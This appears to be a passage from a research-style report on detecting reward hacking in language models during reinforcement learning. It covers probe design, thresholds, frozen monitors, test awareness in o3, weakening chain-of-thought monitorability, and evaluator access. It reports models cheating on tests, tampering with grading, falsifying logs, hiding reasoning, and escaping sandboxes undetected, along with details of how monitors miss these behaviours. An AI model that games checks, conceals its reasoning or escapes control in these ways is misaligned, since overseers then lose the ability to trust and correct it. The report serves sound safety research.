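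This arithmetic fits what happened in their runs without a monitor. Cheating took over in every run on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on easy ones, where it took over about 70 steps later on average. They counted a run as hacking once cheating answers outnumbered correct ones, so the model can start cheating well before the recorded onset.

During reinforcement learning, a monitor has to judge answers written after it was built, and the length and style of those answers keep changing. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less reliable, so a developer who includes the monitor's score in the reward needs a separate check on the model's behaviour.

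### Choosing a layer and a threshold

Wong and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. Besides the coding problems, they built a medical chat task that gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and a biography task whose scoring encouraged invented detail. They fitted probes at layers 9, 18, 22, 27 and 35 and kept the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out examples. They trained some probes on the hack itself, using answers from three finished runs, and others on a related behaviour, such as general deception for the coding task.

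| Task | Fitted on the hack itself | Fitted on a related behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | layer 22, AUROC 0.983 | layer 22, AUROC 0.84 |
| Medical chat | layer 18, AUROC 0.911 | layer 27, AUROC 0.65 |
| Biographies | layer 18, AUROC 0.918 | layer 18, AUROC 0.68 |

The chosen layers are all between halfway and three-quarters of the way up the network, similar to those used for deception probes. In the medical chat, the best layer changed with the training examples even though the hack was the same. The researchers chose layers for accuracy on complete answers, so the table can't show which layer would have detected the hack earliest in training.

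The probes in the middle column are clearly better, but a developer can fit them only after training models that cheat. Each run took 8 to 12 hours on one high-end processor, so an academic group can sacrifice a few runs to get such models, but a company with a single large run probably can't.

Thresholds didn't transfer well either. The researchers set three alarm thresholds using the deception data, then applied the probe to answers from the coding task.

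| Intended false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate on coding answers | Cheating answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

To catch most of the cheating, a developer would have had to flag two in five honest answers. Performance could drop further once training was under way. The biography probe caught 68% of hacks in the labelled examples, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model began hacking during training. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training.

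### Why longer answers mislead a simple probe

Wong and colleagues' first probes either averaged the activations over the whole answer or read only the last token. Both kinds were very sensitive to the answer's length, which was a problem because answers grew longer during training.

Averaging scores across tokens dilutes the signal from the hack in longer answers. Suppose 20 tokens in an answer carry out the hack and score 0.9, and all the others score 0.1. The average is 0.26 in a 100-token answer but 0.13 in a 500-token answer, although the hack is the same. A last-token probe depends on how much of the hack the final activation still reflects, which may also change as the answer gets longer.

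The researchers switched to a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. If token $t$ has the score $v_t$ and the learned relevance $q_t$, the score for the answer is

$$s = \sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q_t}}{\sum_u e^{q_u}}.$$

If the 20 tokens in the example have a relevance of 5 and the rest have 0, the short answer scores 0.88 and the long one 0.79, so length still affects the score, but much less.

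*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averaged the eight highest token scores, reading layers 18 and 24 of Qwen3-8B. This avoids dilution but can inflate the scores of longer answers, which contain more tokens that might score high by chance. The model's answers had at most 600 tokens per turn, which limited the effect.

### Monitors that stay frozen while the model learns

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tests whether a developer could build a probe before the model has ever cheated. It uses two public versions of GPT-OSS-20B, the original and one that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had trained for 360 RL steps on coding problems with three known loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. Five of the original model's 1,995 answers exploited a loophole.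 After RL, a rule-based check flagged 970 answers.

They had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, write about a thousand solutions. Some used a loophole, some considered one and rejected it, and the rest never mentioned any. They ran these texts through the *original* GPT-OSS and recorded its activations at layer 11, near the middle of the network. The monitor compresses the activations of all tokens so far into 128 numbers, $z_t$. It is trained to predict the next set of 128 numbers and to make the first number indicate hacking, so the score is $s_t = \sigma(z_{t,0})$.

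They then froze the monitor and applied it to 553 answers from the model after RL. It separated hacking tokens from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.995, better than a linear probe or a difference in means fitted on the same texts. When set to raise an alarm if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7, it caught every answer labelled as a hack and flagged 14 others. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit, so some are arguably not false alarms.

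This is the best evidence so far that a frozen monitor can keep working during RL, but the test favoured the monitor in several ways. Ustaomeroglu and Qu knew the three loopholes in advance, and they had read answers from the trained model before designing the prompts for the synthetic texts. They left out tokens where the model only considered cheating, which are the hardest to classify, and they describe the alarm rule as exploratory. The synthetic hacks were shorter than the honest solutions, so a classifier that scores whole answers could have relied partly on length.

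The comparison covers only two points in training, step 0 and step 360, so it can't show how many training steps of warning the monitor would give. It does show some warning within an answer. In a version of the monitor trained without hacking labels, the internal state on average began to resemble hacking before the first token that the labels marked as hacking.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained new models with the frozen monitor's score as part of the reward, for up to 720 steps. They fed the old labelled answers through these models, and the monitor still detected nearly all the hacks. This shows that it could detect familiar hacks from changed activations, but not that it would detect a new kind of hack.

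Jiang and colleagues' monitor also kept working during reinforcement learning. Without a penalty based on the monitor's score, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests relied on cheating. With a strong penalty, the share fell to between 1% and 5% over 120 steps. In a repeat with a 14-billion-parameter model, the monitor's AUROC on the trained model's answers was 0.993. However, the prompts in these experiments permitted shortcuts. Under a neutral prompt, the untrained model took them only 0.9% of the time.

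Changing the task hurt the monitor's performance more than continued training did. On a different set of coding problems, the version that had scored best in cross-validation had an AUROC of 0.634, while a version that had scored slightly lower had 0.917. On the original task, using only features of the finished code gave an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.987 using activations. For hacks that leave evidence in the code, the main benefit of monitoring activations is therefore detecting the hack before the code is finished.

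Jiang and colleagues' most useful result for early warning comes from problems where the model could edit the tests. Monitors trained only on *successful* cheating, with failed attempts labeled as honest, scored an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.65 at detecting attempted cheating. Monitors trained on attempts reached 0.96 or more. A model that has just started to tamper with tests may often fail, so a monitor trained only on successes could miss it when a warning would help most.

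### Cheating and broader misbehaviour

A model that learns to reward hack can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model's scores on tests of broader misbehaviour, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, rose sharply at about the time it learned to hack.

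The start of hacking was therefore a good sign of trouble, but it gave little or no warning before the broader misbehaviour began. For earlier warning, a developer would need a signal that precedes the hacking. The Jacobian lens gave a hint of one in a model that had been trained on text about cheating before RL.

By the same logic, if the insurance company's sales model learns to exploit a flaw in the simulated customer, such as a habit of accepting any claim about flood cover, the company should fix the flaw and immediately test the model for dishonesty elsewhere.

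### Talk of tests during o3's training

In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced remarks about testing through part of the RL that produced o3, a commercial model. This part of training targeted capabilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while on tests of engineering ability it stayed at zero.

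In OLMo, remarks about testing seem to have come largely from the example answers used in SFT. That explanation fits o3 less well, because the increase came during RL and the training included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase either. In a test where the model could falsify a log, reasoning about oversight and grading became steadily more common, while the model's reasoning hardly changed in total length.

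The incentives in the prompt mattered, though. In one test, remarks about evaluation increased over training when the model was told that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, but not when it was told that scoring below the threshold would do so.

Keyword searches could also miss the change. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be judging it, and the researchers found these words only by reading many transcripts. A word list fixed at the start of training would have become less complete as training went on.

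The increase didn't predict more misbehaviour. The rate of misaligned actions fluctuated without a clear net change, and successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed rare. The researchers saw no sign of a villainous persona like the one OpenAI's toxic-persona feature detected in fine-tuned GPT-4o. They also ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study and found no misaligned answers.

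Still, the increase makes behavioural tests harder to compare across checkpoints. If a model recognises a test 2% of the time at one checkpoint and 20% of the time at a later one, better behaviour at the later checkpoint could reflect a better disposition or more frequent recognition of the test.

Changes between this stretch of RL and release differed by test. In the log test, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. This reasoning barely changed in an impossible coding task (62.1% to 58.3%). In the test about blocking deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A developer who had followed only the log test would have concluded that the problem was nearly gone.

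### When less of the reasoning is written down

All of the o3 evidence comes from what the model wrote. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading a model's written reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and final answers alone. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

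A model's written reasoning could become less informative if the model does more of the work without writing it down or gets better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured both abilities. Better text prediction in pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without written steps. RL and training on model-generated text could increase control over the written steps. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

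Earlier work by OpenAI found that larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better, but that this control fell quickly with more post-training and longer thinking. The newer study is less reassuring because it shows that a developer can't count on RL to keep this control low.

AISI has seen the same trend in models it tested before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One measure is the hardest mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it.

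AISI also told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

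A fall in suspicious remarks over the course of training, like the one in o3's log test, is therefore weaker evidence that the model has improved.

Reasoning that a model no longer writes down must happen in its activations, so layer readings should become more valuable. Claude's silent arithmetic, for example, appeared only in the lens readings. But layer readings may also become harder to check, because researchers often rely on written reasoning to find out whether an internal reading is correct. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's labels came partly from a judge that read the model's reasoning. Without that text, they would have had to label much of each answer some other way.

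This is a reason to test internal monitors soon. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that OpenAI is using models' written reasoning to validate other detection methods while that reasoning is still legible. A probe whose results match the written reasoning at early checkpoints might remain useful at later ones, where the model writes less, provided that the training in between does not make it inaccurate.

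### What developers do and what it costs

According to AISI, developers already monitor models' actions, read their written reasoning, run behavioural evaluations and probe activations. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts at AI companies, in government and elsewhere. In May 2026, AISI judged that existing techniques largely worked for the systems of the time.

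In published examples, different companies use different parts of this toolkit. OpenAI compared o3 checkpoints from one stretch of RL by reading what the model wrote rather than its activations. Anthropic read activations with the Jacobian lens at four stages of training. The attention probe that Wong and colleagues used comes from a project to build production-ready probes for Google's Gemini. None of these examples establishes that a company routinely reads activations at every checkpoint of a commercial training run.

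Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to monitoring during RL. RL already generates and scores answers at every step (256 per step in Wong and colleagues' runs), and a probe can reuse the activations. Jiang and colleagues' monitor took 0.1 seconds of a training step that lasted about 107 seconds. A probe that relied on a follow-up question to the model about its honesty took 0.7 seconds.

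That covers only the tasks the model is training on. A coding run won't show whether the model has begun to flatter users, and o3's remarks about alignment tests appeared only because OpenAI ran separate tests on saved checkpoints. Separate tests take more work, since the model has to generate new answers and a person or a program has to grade them. Saving the checkpoints also takes a little storage. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes, so 50 of them take 3.2 terabytes, not counting the data needed to resume training.

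As in fine-tuning, the larger costs are labels and calibration.

### Who can see checkpoints and layers

Most outside evaluators test a model through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers. They sometimes get a pre-release version, which is not the same as a series of checkpoints. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can read every layer.

| | Answers | Activations | Earlier checkpoints |
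|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator with ordinary API access | yes | no | occasionally a pre-release version |
| Anyone, for an open-weight model | yes | yes | only if published |
| Developer | yes | yes | if saved |

Access therefore often determines which of the two axes outsiders choose. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could compare activations before and after RL because OpenAI had published the original model and AISI had published the trained one, but nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same for o3.

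*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a way around this. Independent evaluators would work inside a developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. They would assess how the company monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally, and how well its models are aligned throughout their lifecycle. The alignment assessments could include checkpoints from training, which Apollo Research had asked for when it called for outside assessments of training runs.

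Charnock and colleagues propose running these assessments continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Evaluators on site could come across trade secrets, so the proposed safeguards include supervising them, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor.

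The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and each company has already hosted a short visit. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a sandbox and broken into another company's systems. The evaluators could not query the model involved, so they could not run new behavioural tests or take new readings from its layers.
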